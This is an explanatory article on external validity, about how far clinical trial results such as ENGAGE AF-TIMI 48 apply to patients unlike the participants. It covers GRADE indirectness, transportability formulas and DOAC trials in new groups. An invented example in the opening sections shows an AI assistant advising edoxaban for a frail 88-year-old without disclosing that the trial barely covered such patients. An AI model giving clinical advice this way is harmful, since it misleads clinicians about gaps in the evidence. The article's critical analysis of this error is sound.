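# External Validity Errors When AI Assistants Apply Trial Results to Patients

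## What a trial result covers and what an AI assistant does with it

A clinical trial measures a treatment's effect on its participants, at the doses they took and in the clinics that treated them. Doctors then use the result to treat other people. External validity (also called generalizability) is how far the result holds for other patients, doses and settings. Applicability is the narrower question of whether a result can reasonably be used for a particular patient. More and more clinicians consult AI assistants that answer clinical questions, and these assistants can apply a result to people the trial didn't cover without indicating this in the answer.

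Suppose a clinician asks an AI assistant whether edoxaban would suit an 88-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. She is severely frail, has high blood pressure and weighs 52 kg. Edoxaban is one of the direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs), the newer blood thinners. The assistant replies that edoxaban prevents strokes about as well as warfarin, the older drug, with less major bleeding, and cites ENGAGE AF-TIMI 48, a trial of 21,105 patients in 46 countries.

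This example uses a real trial, but the woman and the answer are invented. The answer gives the trial's overall result correctly, but very few of the trial's patients were like her. In *Clinical outcomes in patients with atrial fibrillation and frailty*, Wilkinson, Wu and colleagues (2020) grouped 20,867 of the participants by a frailty index, the share of 40 possible health problems that each person had. Only 360 of them (1.7%) were severely frail, 3,528 were aged 80 or over, and 104 (about one in two hundred) were both.

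### What randomisation secures

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance. ENGAGE had three groups of equal size: warfarin, edoxaban 60 mg once a day, and edoxaban 30 mg once a day. Patients who had reduced kidney function or low body weight, or who took certain interacting drugs, received half the allotted edoxaban dose, so the woman above would have taken 30 mg in the higher-dose group. Random assignment made the groups alike on average at the start, even in traits nobody measured. Investigators can therefore attribute a later difference in strokes or bleeding to the drugs, after allowing for chance.

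The trial also hid which drug each patient was taking. Every patient took two sets of pills, one of them a dummy, and the edoxaban patients got sham results for the blood test that guides warfarin dosing. A committee that did not know who was taking what judged each suspected stroke and bleed. Such precautions give a trial internal validity, meaning that its comparison is free of bias. A trial can have excellent internal validity and still be a poor guide to someone who was not in it.

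Reviewers compare a trial with a clinical question by breaking both into four parts: population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). Thomas, Kneale and colleagues (2024) build review questions this way in *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane systematic reviews. In ENGAGE, the population was people with atrial fibrillation and a moderate or high risk of stroke, the intervention was edoxaban in either of two regimens, and the comparator was dose-adjusted warfarin. The main outcomes were stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body, and major bleeding, over a median of 2.8 years.

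The clinician's question also has a PICO, which may differ from the trial's in more than the patient's frailty. ENGAGE compared edoxaban with warfarin and had no untreated group, so its comparator matches her question if she is choosing between those two drugs, but not if she is deciding whether to give a blood thinner at all.

### Who could enter, and who did

Eligibility criteria determine who can enter a trial. For ENGAGE, patients needed atrial fibrillation documented in the previous year and a stroke-risk score of at least 2. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The trial excluded, among others, people who had badly impaired kidneys (a creatinine clearance below 30 ml/min), had a high risk of bleeding, or could not follow the study procedures.

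Eligibility rules are applied before randomisation, so they do not affect internal validity. But they are central to external validity, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the standard checklist for trial reports. Many are meant to protect people whom the treatment might hurt, but others have little justification. The same commentary cites an analysis of 283 trial reports from leading medical journals, in which 84% had at least one poorly justified exclusion.

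The woman in the example has 2 points, one for age and one for blood pressure. She could have joined the trial unless an investigator had judged her bleeding risk too high. An assistant that checked her details against the published criteria would find that she meets them, but would learn almost nothing about whether the result holds for her. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about systematic reviews. A review may define its population broadly, but how widely its findings apply depends on who the studies recruited.

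Much of the selection happens before anyone applies the eligibility criteria. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, gives the example of a blood pressure trial run from a hospital clinic. Fewer than 10% of people with high blood pressure attend such clinics. Only one of the hospital's ten physicians takes part, and that physician mostly sees young patients whose blood pressure resists treatment. The patients are therefore unrepresentative before screening begins, and the trial report will rarely mention this.

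Exclusions further narrow the range of patients a trial covers. Rothwell cites a 1992 review of 214 trials of heart attack drugs in which over 60% excluded people older than 75, the age group in which more than half of heart attacks occur. Large trials can include many older patients, as in ENGAGE, where 40% were 75 or older. Even so, the median age in the DOAC trials was only 70 to 73, according to *Oral anticoagulation in very elderly patients with atrial fibrillation*, a report from an Italian-led patient register.

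The usual remedy is to compare one's patient with the table of baseline characteristics in the trial report. Rothwell shows how this can fail, using two trials of the blood thinner warfarin in people who had already had a stroke or a warning of one. The patients in the first trial had atrial fibrillation and those in the second had a normal heart rhythm, but the two groups were otherwise fairly similar on paper. Bleeding inside the skull was still 19 times as frequent in the second trial, even after adjustment for the recorded differences and for the intensity of treatment. The table had left out whatever difference between the patients explained this. Rothwell concludes that how patients were referred, investigated and diagnosed is often more informative than the table.

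### When a difference matters

Most differences between a patient and a trial's participants are harmless. The exceptions are effect modifiers, which are characteristics of the patient or setting that change the size or direction of a treatment's effect. Age is an effect modifier for dabigatran, another DOAC. Compared with warfarin, dabigatran causes less major bleeding outside the skull in younger patients but, at the higher of its two doses, more in people aged 80 and over. The setting can also change a treatment's effect. Rothwell reports that in a European trial of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery, the benefit varied greatly between countries because the operation prevents strokes only if it is done soon after the symptoms. Patients in Belgium and Holland entered the trial a median of three weeks after their last symptoms, compared with more than two months in the United Kingdom.

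Any trial cut into enough subgroups will show differences by chance, so it is easy to see effect modifiers where there are none. Stating the expected direction of an effect beforehand is a good safeguard. In *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 336 protocols for pooled re-analyses of patient-level trial data that included a search for modifiers. Only 12 specified an expected direction for even one modifier. An AI assistant that repeats a subgroup finding from this literature may therefore be reporting a chance difference.

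Whether an effect "changes" from one patient to the next also depends on how one measures it. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, distinguish relative measures, which divide the risk in one group by the risk in the other, from absolute measures, which subtract. Take a relative risk of 0.75, so that treated patients run three quarters of the risk they would otherwise run. With a baseline risk of 20%, treatment brings the risk down to 15% and saves 5 people in 100. With a baseline risk of 4%, it brings the risk to 3% and saves 1 in 100. In general:

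absolute saving = baseline risk × (1 − relative risk)

If the treatment also causes a serious bleed in 2 of every 100 people, and a bleed is as bad as the event the treatment prevents, then on balance the treatment helps the first group and harms the second, even though its relative effect is the same in both.

Relative effects tend to vary less between populations than absolute effects do. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, cite empirical studies that support this long-standing assumption, which is why reviewers usually pool relative effects and then apply them to different baseline risks. It is still an assumption for each new population, and someone still has to find that population's baseline risk.

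The 88-year-old has a high baseline risk of both stroke and major bleeding. Wilkinson and colleagues found that every four additional health problems on their index were associated with a 37% higher risk of stroke or clot and a 42% higher risk of major bleeding. A blood thinner could therefore help her more than the average participant, but it could also do her more harm. Her doctor can't weigh the benefit against the harm if the assistant gives only relative figures.

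### Similar, unstudied, or known to be harmed

Three situations look alike in a hurried answer and call for different advice.

ENGAGE enrolled thousands of people like a 72-year-old with high blood pressure, diabetes and a few other complaints, so its result applies to such a patient. Withholding a result that applies to the patient, or burying it in caveats, is an error called over-restriction.

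A patient may be unstudied, meaning of a kind the evidence did not include. In ENGAGE this is strictly true of someone with a creatinine clearance of 20, since the rules excluded all such people. It is nearly true of the severely frail, because the trial included too few of them to show whether edoxaban caused less bleeding than warfarin. Among these patients there were 12 major bleeds in the higher-dose edoxaban group and 18 in the warfarin group, a hazard ratio (roughly, a relative risk over time) of 0.60. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 1.26, so the data are consistent with both a large reduction in bleeding and a modest increase. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that edoxaban caused less bleeding than warfarin except in people with severe frailty. A reader could easily take this to mean that the advantage disappears in them, but their apparent advantage was bigger than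 that of people with mild to moderate frailty, whose hazard ratio was 0.75.

Patients missing from one trial may have been studied in another. ELDERCARE-AF, a Japanese trial, enrolled only people aged 80 or over whom doctors considered unsuitable for standard blood thinners, and NEJM Journal Watch counts 630 participants aged 85 or over in its analysis by age. *Pharmacokinetics of Edoxaban 15 mg in Very Elderly Patients* reports that strokes and clots fell from 6.7% a year on placebo to 2.3% on edoxaban, while major bleeding rose from 1.8% to 3.3%. These participants were far closer to the woman in age, and the trial had the untreated comparison that ENGAGE lacked. However, the dose was 15 mg, half of what she would have taken in ENGAGE's higher-dose group. Another trial, AVERROES, compared the DOAC apixaban with aspirin and included 366 people aged 85 or over. *Efficacy and safety of apixaban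 compared with aspirin in the elderly* found that older patients benefited more than younger ones, in both relative and absolute terms. These trials don't settle her case, but they make it hard to read the gap in ENGAGE as a warning.

In the third situation, the evidence shows that the treatment harms such patients. The nearest example is FRAIL-AF, which took 1,330 frail people aged 75 or over who were already on warfarin or a similar drug, and switched half of them to a DOAC. Those who switched had more bleeding (hazard ratio 1.69) and no fewer clots; *Navigating Anticoagulation Decisions in Atrial Fibrillation and Frailty Comorbidity* puts the harm at one extra bleed for every 17 people switched. If the 88-year-old were doing well on warfarin, advising her to switch would go against direct evidence. But an assistant can also take a finding of harm too far. She might be starting treatment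 for the first time, and the same review warns against extending FRAIL-AF to people new to blood thinners. Even for switching, the evidence is mixed. *Switching from Vitamin K Antagonists to Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, a 2026 meta-analysis of four studies, not all of them randomised, found no significant difference in bleeding overall.

Assuming that a treatment would harm a patient because trials didn't study similar patients can deny that patient a treatment that would help. Fabbri, Maestri and Muratori (2025), in *Anticoagulation in Frail Older Adults with Non-Valvular Atrial Fibrillation*, note that guidelines do not consider frailty alone a reason to withhold blood thinners, but that frail patients often go without them, and that almost one in four older adults on a direct oral anticoagulant gets too low a dose. They judge that the benefit still outweighs the harm in frail patients,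 though by less as frailty worsens. The direct evidence for this comes from two observational studies, in which the treated patients may simply have been healthier than the untreated ones.

Treating an unstudied patient as a studied one is over-extension: applying a result beyond what the evidence and a stated justification support, without saying so. The stated justification matters, since doctors extend results all the time and often with good reason. Over-extension can run in three directions:

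- Population: an answer promises the severely frail 88-year-old less bleeding on edoxaban because ENGAGE's participants as a whole bled less.
- Dose: an answer suggests 30 mg "to be safe" for a patient who meets none of the reduction criteria, and quotes the stroke rate of the 60 mg regimen (1.47 per 100 patients a year, against 1.95 for the 30 mg regimen).
- Setting: an answer quotes the low complication rate of a neck-artery trial that had turned away 40% of the surgeons who applied, to a patient whose local surgeons never faced such a test. Rothwell cites later case series in which deaths from the operation were eight times as frequent.

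### How an assistant arrives at its answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Without outside sources, it can use only what it learned in training, which goes out of date, and it can produce false statements as fluently as true ones.

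Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the common remedy, in which the system first fetches documents and the model then writes its answer from them. *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) compared eight commercial RAG tools, including OpenEvidence. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation in which RAG raised the accuracy of GPT-4, now an old model, from 73% to 80% on multiple-choice medical questions. Such questions have one listed right answer, so they are a weak test of whether a result fits an unusual patient.

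The path from question to answer has four steps.

To prepare for the fetch step, the system's builders cut documents into short passages and convert each into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* used 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents, split into overlapping passages of at most 500 tokens, or a few hundred words. The system converts the clinician's question into a vector too and returns the nearest passages, meaning those most similar in wording and subject. A passage about edoxaban in atrial fibrillation will therefore rank high whether its patients were 60 or 90, and the trial's exclusions may be in another passage or missing from the collection. Rothwell cites a review of trials important enough to prompt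 official alerts to doctors in the United States. These trials had 31 eligibility criteria on average, of which 63% appeared in the main trial report and 19% in the alert.

When summarising, the model condenses the passages into a claim, such as "edoxaban causes less major bleeding than warfarin". The claim needs a population, a dose and a comparator to be usable, and each makes it longer.

Before applying a trial result to a patient, the clinician or the AI assistant has to compare the patient with the trial's participants. This requires facts about the trial that the retrieved passages may lack and facts about the patient that the clinician may not have typed.

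Advise. The model recommends a drug and perhaps a dose, with more or less confidence.

In a basic RAG system, only retrieval is a separate step. The model does everything else while writing its answer, and the design doesn't require it to check whether the patient matches the trial population. The invented example answer about edoxaban accurately summarised a real trial, then gave advice without making that check.

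## How to judge whether a result applies to a patient

The invented answer about edoxaban didn't include a comparison of the 88-year-old with the people in the trial. To call that an error, we need a standard for what the comparison should involve. Doctors have checklists for this, the panels that write treatment guidelines have a rating system, and statisticians have a formula. All of these require some judgement, and experts disagree about what to assume when nobody has studied similar patients.

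### What to ask about the trial and the patient

Rothwell's *External validity of randomised controlled trials* (2005) lists 39 features of a trial that can limit its external validity. They cover the setting, the selection of patients, the patients' characteristics, differences between the trial protocol and routine practice, the outcomes and follow-up, and the adverse effects. Checking the patient against the eligibility criteria would miss many of them.

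Some trials give everyone the drug for a while before randomisation and drop those who do badly on it. Two trials of carvedilol, a beta-blocker for heart failure, lost 6% and 9% of their eligible patients this way, mostly to worsening heart failure and other adverse events, some of them fatal. Complications were much rarer after randomisation, but that lower rate describes people who had already tolerated the drug, and a patient about to take a first dose may not tolerate it. Investigators in a trial of tacrine for Alzheimer's disease went further, trying various doses on 632 people and admitting to the main comparison only the 215 who had measurably improved.

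A patient who closely matches the participants can also need to know about a different outcome from the one the trial reported. The anti-clotting drug dipyridamole lowers the combined risk of stroke, heart attack and vascular death, but it seems to have no effect on heart attacks alone. The combined result would mislead a patient whose main risk is a heart attack. Similarly, most trials of new epilepsy drugs follow patients for only a few weeks, although many patients need treatment for years.

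The checklist has no scoring rule, and Rothwell thinks that using it takes clinical rather than statistical expertise. For example, 62 patients in the European neck-artery trial were randomly assigned to surgery but did not have it because their surgeon or anaesthetist judged them too frail. Their recorded characteristics were similar to those of the other patients, yet over five years 52% of them had a stroke or died, compared with 27% of the patients assigned to medical treatment. The doctors had noticed something that the trial's records left out, and an AI assistant working from typed details could not have seen it.

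Rothwell's list starts from the trial. Dans, Dans and colleagues (1998), in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, addressed the doctor who must decide whether a result applies to one particular patient. Students still learn the question in this form. *Do the results apply to your patient?*, an open teaching text from the CAUL OER Collective, teaches them to check first whether the patient would have been eligible for the trial. If not, the result may still apply, so they ask whether the reason for the exclusion would make the treatment less effective or cause more side effects. They also consider whether the patient's other medicines could interact with the treatment and whether the patient is likely to keep to the dose.

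### How GRADE rates a mismatch

Guideline panels need a more uniform procedure, and most use GRADE. With it, they rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and can drop one or more levels for each serious weakness. One such weakness is indirectness, a mismatch between the evidence and the question.

Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, give the current rules. A panel writes down the PICO of its own question and sets it beside the PICO of the studies as the investigators actually carried them out. For each substantial difference, the panel judges how likely it is that the size of the effect would change substantially. The likelier this is, the stronger the case for lowering the rating. Guyatt and colleagues expect the four parts to cause trouble to different degrees:

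| Part of the PICO | Example of a mismatch | Likelihood of a lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Trials in adults, question about children | Low |
| Intervention | Different dose, or participants who did not take the drug | Intermediate |
| Comparator | Placebo or an inferior older drug, where an effective treatment exists | Substantial |
| Outcome | Trials measured bone density, patients care about fractures | High |

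Differences in population are the least worrying because relative effects are usually similar across kinds of patient. The panel would not normally lower the rating if the participants were somewhat older than the target patients or had other illnesses more often. A poor comparator is more worrying. For example, eight trials of newer antipsychotic drugs compared them with 20 mg a day of the older drug haloperidol, far above the recommended dose, which exaggerated the newer drugs' advantage in side effects.

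Reviewers can test whether an effect differs between old and young patients when trials have enrolled both. If nearly everyone was young, they have no data for this test, so the panel has to reason from basic research or from similar diseases, which Guyatt and colleagues call "less secure".

The same trial can be direct evidence for one question and indirect evidence for another. In a trial of more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, some were invited to have a colonoscopy to screen for bowel cancer. Many didn't attend, and in Poland only a third did. The invitations reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. That result is direct evidence for an official deciding whether to set up a screening programme, but indirect evidence for a patient who asks what will happen if she has the test. In an analysis of the Norwegian participants,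 the estimated reduction among people who attend was 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000, though with a greater risk of bias. An assistant that gave the patient the 18% figure would have the right trial and population, but would be telling her the effect of being invited instead of the effect of having the test.

Panels sometimes declare that there is no evidence when they only lack direct evidence. Guyatt and colleagues warn against this, using the example of people on dialysis who need a new heart valve. A mechanical valve requires long-term blood thinners and a tissue valve does not, but studies in dialysis patients provided very uncertain evidence about bleeding. Reviewers turned to five trials of warfarin against placebo in other populations, in which warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding (rate ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). After lowering their certainty rating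 because this evidence was indirect, they still had moderate certainty that mechanical valves would cause more bleeding.

### A panel that showed its judgement

In 2011 the World Health Organization published a guideline on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections among men who have sex with men and transgender people in poorer countries. The guideline panel found no direct evidence for transgender people, according to *Using GRADE methodology for the development of public health guidelines* (Akl, Kennedy and colleagues, 2012). The panel judged that this mismatch was not serious enough to lower the rating of the evidence, so the recommendations covered transgender people too. Akl and colleagues add that the mismatch was probably greater for behavioural programmes than for screening.

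The panel faced a second mismatch, because for many questions all the evidence came from rich countries. It left the rating for condoms unchanged but lowered the rating for serosorting, which means choosing partners with the same HIV status. Serosorting depends on regular, accessible, high-quality HIV testing, which poorer countries often lack.

That is a good reason because it identifies something the practice depends on and where it is missing. Akl and colleagues report no comparable reason for the judgement about transgender people, so a sceptical reader has little to examine. The judgement also had less influence on the final ratings than it might have had, because most of the evidence was observational and 12 of the 15 graded recommendations rested on low or very low quality evidence. Still, readers can find out that the panel extended the evidence to people nobody had studied, while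 the clinician who asked about edoxaban was given no such notice.

A GRADE rating on its own doesn't give that notice either. "Moderate" can describe direct evidence with some other flaw, or good evidence about different patients. *The Semmelweis Framework* (Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding the word "direct" or "indirect" to the rating. Before issuing a recommendation based on indirect evidence, a panel would also have to confirm that direct evidence is absent or insufficient and write down its reasoning. If it could not, it would make no recommendation. Nagavci and colleagues developed the scheme on 30 published recommendations but did not measure how often reviewers agree on the label, so its reliability is unknown. The labels would be just as useful on a rating produced by software.

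### Recalculating the effect for a different mix of patients

GRADE indicates how far to trust a result elsewhere, without estimating what the result would be. Statisticians treat that as a problem of transportability, the conditions under which an effect measured in one population can be calculated for another. The basic formula is a weighted average:

effect in the target group = sum, over all patient types, of (share of the type in the target group × effect in that type in the trial)

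A hypothetical drug prevents a stroke in 4 of every 100 patients under 75 and in none of those aged 75 or over. In the trial, 90% of the patients were under 75. At a clinic that wants to use the drug, half are.

- Trial: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 percentage points, or 28 patients treated for each one helped
- Clinic: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.0 percentage points, or 50 patients treated for each one helped

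The second figure is the one needed to plan the clinic's budget, but neither figure applies to an individual patient, because both are averages across age groups that respond differently. One in 25 patients under 75 benefits, and no older patients do.

*Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (Zou, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) sets out the five assumptions behind the calculation. Three concern the trial, and a well-designed randomised trial meets them: the recorded outcomes are those of the assigned treatments, the groups are comparable, and every type of participant could have received either treatment. The other two concern applying the result to new patients.

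One assumption is that patients of the same recorded type would have the same outcomes on average, inside or outside the trial. The data generally cannot confirm this, because an unmeasured trait may make the outcomes differ. Ross, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population*, point out that a weaker version is enough to estimate the difference between two treatments. Investigators then need to measure only the effect modifiers that are more or less common in the target group than in the trial. In the example, age is the only such modifier. If poor kidney function also weakened the drug, and the clinic's younger patients had worse kidneys than the trial's, the true figure would be below 2.0 and the calculation would not reveal this.

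The other assumption is that every type of patient in the target group had some chance of entering the trial. Suppose that a fifth of the clinic's patients have severe kidney disease, that the trial excluded all such people, and that the remaining patients are again half under 75 and half older:

effect in the clinic = 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × ?

The question mark in the formula is the drug's effect in the patients the trial excluded, which is unknown. The average would be 2.4 points if the drug helped these patients as much as it helps young patients, but zero if it harmed 8 in 100 of them. A larger trial with the same exclusions would not reduce this uncertainty.

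According to Zou and colleagues, one can either add assumptions or narrow the target population. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, also recommend restricting the question or not extrapolating when the overlap is too poor. The clinic could limit its question to the 80% of its patients whom the trial covered, for whom the average is again 2.0 points. The clinic would then have no answer from this trial for a patient with severe kidney disease.

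More often, a trial has few patients of a given type rather than none, as with the severely frail in ENGAGE. A statistical model can then extend the trend among the other patients to that type. Zou and colleagues did this for a trial of depression care in 150 people who had recently had a heart attack or a related emergency. They used a national collection of health records to estimate the benefit for wider groups of such patients, and found it larger than in the trial. Such estimates depend on the trend continuing where the trial has few patients or none.

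The formula can fail even when the two groups of patients are identical, because trials change how people behave. Ross and colleagues examined a trial of two medicines for opioid addiction. Long-acting naltrexone, which people can start only after several days without opioids, was started by 72% of the participants assigned to it, compared with 94% for buprenorphine-naloxone. In another trial, the figures were 47% and 73%. The first trial paid participants for their time and gave them more contact with staff, which probably helped. Since the records of ordinary patients did not show how many would start each medicine, Ross and colleagues proposed trying a range of plausible values to see how much the result changes.

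### When a smaller benefit becomes a net loss

Suppose the invented drug also causes a serious bleed in 2 of every 100 patients, whatever their age, and that a bleed is as bad as a stroke. The drug then has a net benefit of 1.6 percentage points in the trial and none in the evenly split clinic, where younger patients gain 2 points and older patients lose 2.

A fall in baseline risk alone can also turn a gain into a loss, as in the earlier example of a treatment with a relative risk of 0.75 and a harm of 2 points. Subtracting the harm from the absolute saving shows where this happens:

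net benefit = baseline risk × (1 − relative risk) − harm

In that example the gain disappears at a baseline risk of 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8%.

| Baseline risk of stroke | Strokes prevented per 100 | Serious bleeds caused per 100 | Net benefit per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| 12% | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 8% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4% | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The break-even point also depends on what the patient fears. Glasziou, Guyatt and colleagues, in *Applying the results of trials and systematic reviews to individual patients*, describe a 60-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure and alcoholism. Both her parents had severe strokes, and she is terrified of having one. In a pooled analysis of five trials, warfarin reduced the risk of stroke by 68%. If it also raises the risk of bleeding by 2 percentage points, treatment breaks even at a baseline stroke risk of about 3%. If she considers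 a stroke twice as bad as a bleed, the threshold falls to about 1.5%. Her drinking may increase her risk of bleeding and raise the threshold again, so using a fixed 2-point harm is a simplification.

Trials of blood thinners usually make stroke the primary outcome and treat bleeding as secondary. The econometrician Charles Manski (2026) argues in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* that it may be better to consider the two together, since a patient can have either, both or neither. An assistant that retrieves only a trial's headline result will tend to give bleeding less weight than stroke too.

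### Who has to give a reason

Every patient differs from a trial's participants in some way that nobody has studied. The long-standing advice in evidence-based medicine is to apply the relative effect anyway, unless there is a compelling reason not to. GRADE similarly considers population differences unlikely to cause problems.

It is often reasonable to apply a result to patients who differ from those in the trial, because relative effects usually hold across populations and a trial in every kind of patient is impossible. Excessive doubt can also leave patients undertreated. Rothwell partly blames doubts about external validity for the major under-prescribing of warfarin, particularly in people over 75, who have the highest risk of stroke without treatment. Evidence from more similar patients is not always a better guide, either. Montori, LeBlanc and colleagues (2013), in *Basing information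 on comprehensive, critically appraised, and up-to-date syntheses*, note that subgroup estimates can be so imprecise that the figure for the general population is preferable.

The philosopher Jonathan Fuller calls this default "simple extrapolation" and rejects it, because failing to find a reason for the effect to differ does not show that it stays the same. Manski calls it "wishful extrapolation" when trial results are carried over to clinical populations on untenable assumptions. Trials often enrol volunteers who have no other illness, and many keep both doctor and patient from knowing which drug the patient is taking. In ordinary practice a doctor can try one blood pressure drug after another until one suits the patient, which a blinded trial does not allow. Manski prefers to make weak but credible assumptions and report the range of results they permit. In the kidney example, someone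 who assumes only that the effect in the excluded patients lies between a harm of 8 points and a benefit of 4 would report an average benefit between 0 and 2.4 points.

Part of the dispute is factual, and the evidence supports the first side only up to a point. The evidence that relative effects seldom vary comes largely from comparisons between groups that trials enrolled. It is much weaker for people whom trials excluded, sometimes because investigators feared the drug would harm them. Subgroups are also often too small to reveal a real difference. Applying the result by default is therefore well supported for a patient slightly older than most participants, but poorly supported for one whom the investigators would have excluded for safety.

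Requiring a justification also has a weakness, because nobody can justify ignoring each difference between a patient and the trial participants. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and that takes the same clinical judgement that GRADE panels have to use. Some extensions of trial results to other patients have later been tested in trials, but a doctor usually has to decide without one.

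### Whether a mechanism is reason enough

People who extend a result to new patients often argue that the treatment works in the same way in them. Knowledge of mechanisms has sometimes been enough to decide a recommendation. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the WHO recommended them. The omicron variant then emerged with changes to the protein that the antibodies attach to. No trials tested the drugs against the new variants, but laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised them much less well. Guyatt and colleagues recount that the WHO panel strongly recommended against using the drugs on that basis.

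A treatment can improve a marker of disease but still fail or harm the patient. Rothwell's examples include some drugs that suppressed abnormal heart rhythms after a heart attack. These rhythms are associated with a higher risk of death, but a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths. Another example is fluoride, which made bones denser in people with osteoporosis but caused a major increase in fractures.

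In the antibody case, one broken link in the mechanism was enough to undermine the earlier result, because an antibody that cannot attach to the virus cannot neutralise it. A mechanism can show that a drug will help only if every link holds and the drug does no serious damage by some other route. Mechanisms are therefore a more dependable reason for not extending a result to new patients than for extending it. Side effects are a partial exception. Guyatt and colleagues accept that a drug's adverse effects may be similar whatever disease it treats, so a panel might lower its rating of the evidence on harms by only one level, or not lower it at all.

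Reasoning from mechanisms also risks circularity, which philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. Knowing that a mechanism works the same way in the new patients requires studying them, and a thorough enough study would make it unnecessary to extend the original result. A laboratory test or a measurement of drug levels can often avoid this problem by checking one important link in the mechanism without a full trial. Nagavci and colleagues nevertheless put recommendations that rest only on mechanisms in their lowest class, with those based on case reports and clinical experience. Panels may word these recommendations only as something to "consider".

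### What each default requires of an assistant

If results apply unless there is a compelling reason against it, an assistant has to look for such a reason. It needs to get the relevant facts about the patient, read the trial's exclusions, and search for known effect modifiers and harms. Finding no warning in a few retrieved passages is not enough. For the 88-year-old, the assistant could assume that edoxaban's relative effect on stroke holds, but it would still need her baseline risks. It would also have to say that the data on bleeding in severely frail people are too sparse to settle the question.

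If a result needs justification before it is extended to a patient, the assistant has to say how she differs from the people in the trial and what justifies applying the result to her anyway. It could cite ELDERCARE-AF as evidence in people of her age, and add that those patients took half the dose. Without such a justification, it would give a range or say that the trial does not answer the question. The danger is being too restrictive, since an assistant that demanded special evidence for the 72-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes would be withholding a result that plainly applies.

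Under both defaults, the assistant must disclose a gap in the evidence that could change the decision. The edoxaban answer is therefore an over-extension, even if the drug would suit the woman, because the clinician could not tell from it that the evidence came mostly from patients unlike her. An extension that the assistant labels and supports with a reason is not an over-extension, even if a later trial proves it wrong. The two defaults differ on how to treat patient differences that nobody has studied and that give no particular cause for concern, so anyone who grades an assistant's answers has to say beforehand which default applies.

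## What happened when extended results were tested

In a few cases, investigators have later run a trial in the patients or hospitals to which doctors had extended, or wanted to extend, an earlier result. The best comparison comes from the DOACs, the newer blood thinners. Their original trials showed that they could replace warfarin in most people with atrial fibrillation, and doctors hoped the same would hold for several groups that those trials had excluded or barely included.

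### Blood thinners in three new groups

Clots tend to form on mechanical heart valves, so people who have one take warfarin for life. They need regular blood tests to keep the dose right. The tests measure INR (international normalised ratio), which shows how slowly the blood clots. The large trials of direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs) in atrial fibrillation excluded people with mechanical valves. But a drug that prevents clots in one part of the heart might well prevent them in another, and a DOAC would spare these patients the tests.

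*Dabigatran versus warfarin in patients with mechanical heart valves* (Eikelboom, Connolly and colleagues, 2013) reports RE-ALIGN, a trial that compared the two drugs in patients who had received their valve either within the past week or at least three months earlier. The trial assigned two patients to dabigatran for each one assigned to warfarin. Patients on dabigatran started at 150, 220 or 300 mg twice a day, depending on their kidney function, and doctors adjusted the dose to keep the lowest level in the blood above a set target.

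The investigators stopped the trial after enrolling 252 patients. Nine people on dabigatran (5%) had a stroke, compared with none on warfarin. Seven (4%) had major bleeding, compared with two (2%) on warfarin, and all of these bleeds were into the sac around the heart. The numbers are small, and the difference in bleeding alone would be weak evidence. But patients on dabigatran had both more strokes and more bleeding, so there is no obvious way to correct the dose, because raising it should cause more bleeding and lowering it should cause more clots.

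The possible explanations listed in Patient Care Online include unexpectedly low drug levels in the first four weeks and a difference in how the clots form. In atrial fibrillation, clots mostly form where blood pools in a chamber that no longer contracts properly, whereas the artificial surface of a mechanical valve can itself trigger clotting. A later trial, PROACT Xa, makes it less likely that the problem was specific to dabigatran. It compared apixaban with warfarin in 863 people with one model of mechanical valve, and the investigators also stopped it early because clots were about three times as frequent on apixaban.

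Rheumatic heart disease is damage to the heart valves that follows rheumatic fever, usually in childhood. It affects over 40 million people, mostly in poorer countries, and about a fifth of those with symptoms have atrial fibrillation. In *Rivaroxaban for rheumatic heart disease associated atrial fibrillation*, Karthikeyan, Connolly and colleagues (2022) explain that a DOAC looked attractive for these patients because fewer than half were getting warfarin or a similar drug (a vitamin K antagonist), and only a third reached the right INR. No randomised trial had tested any blood thinner in these patients.

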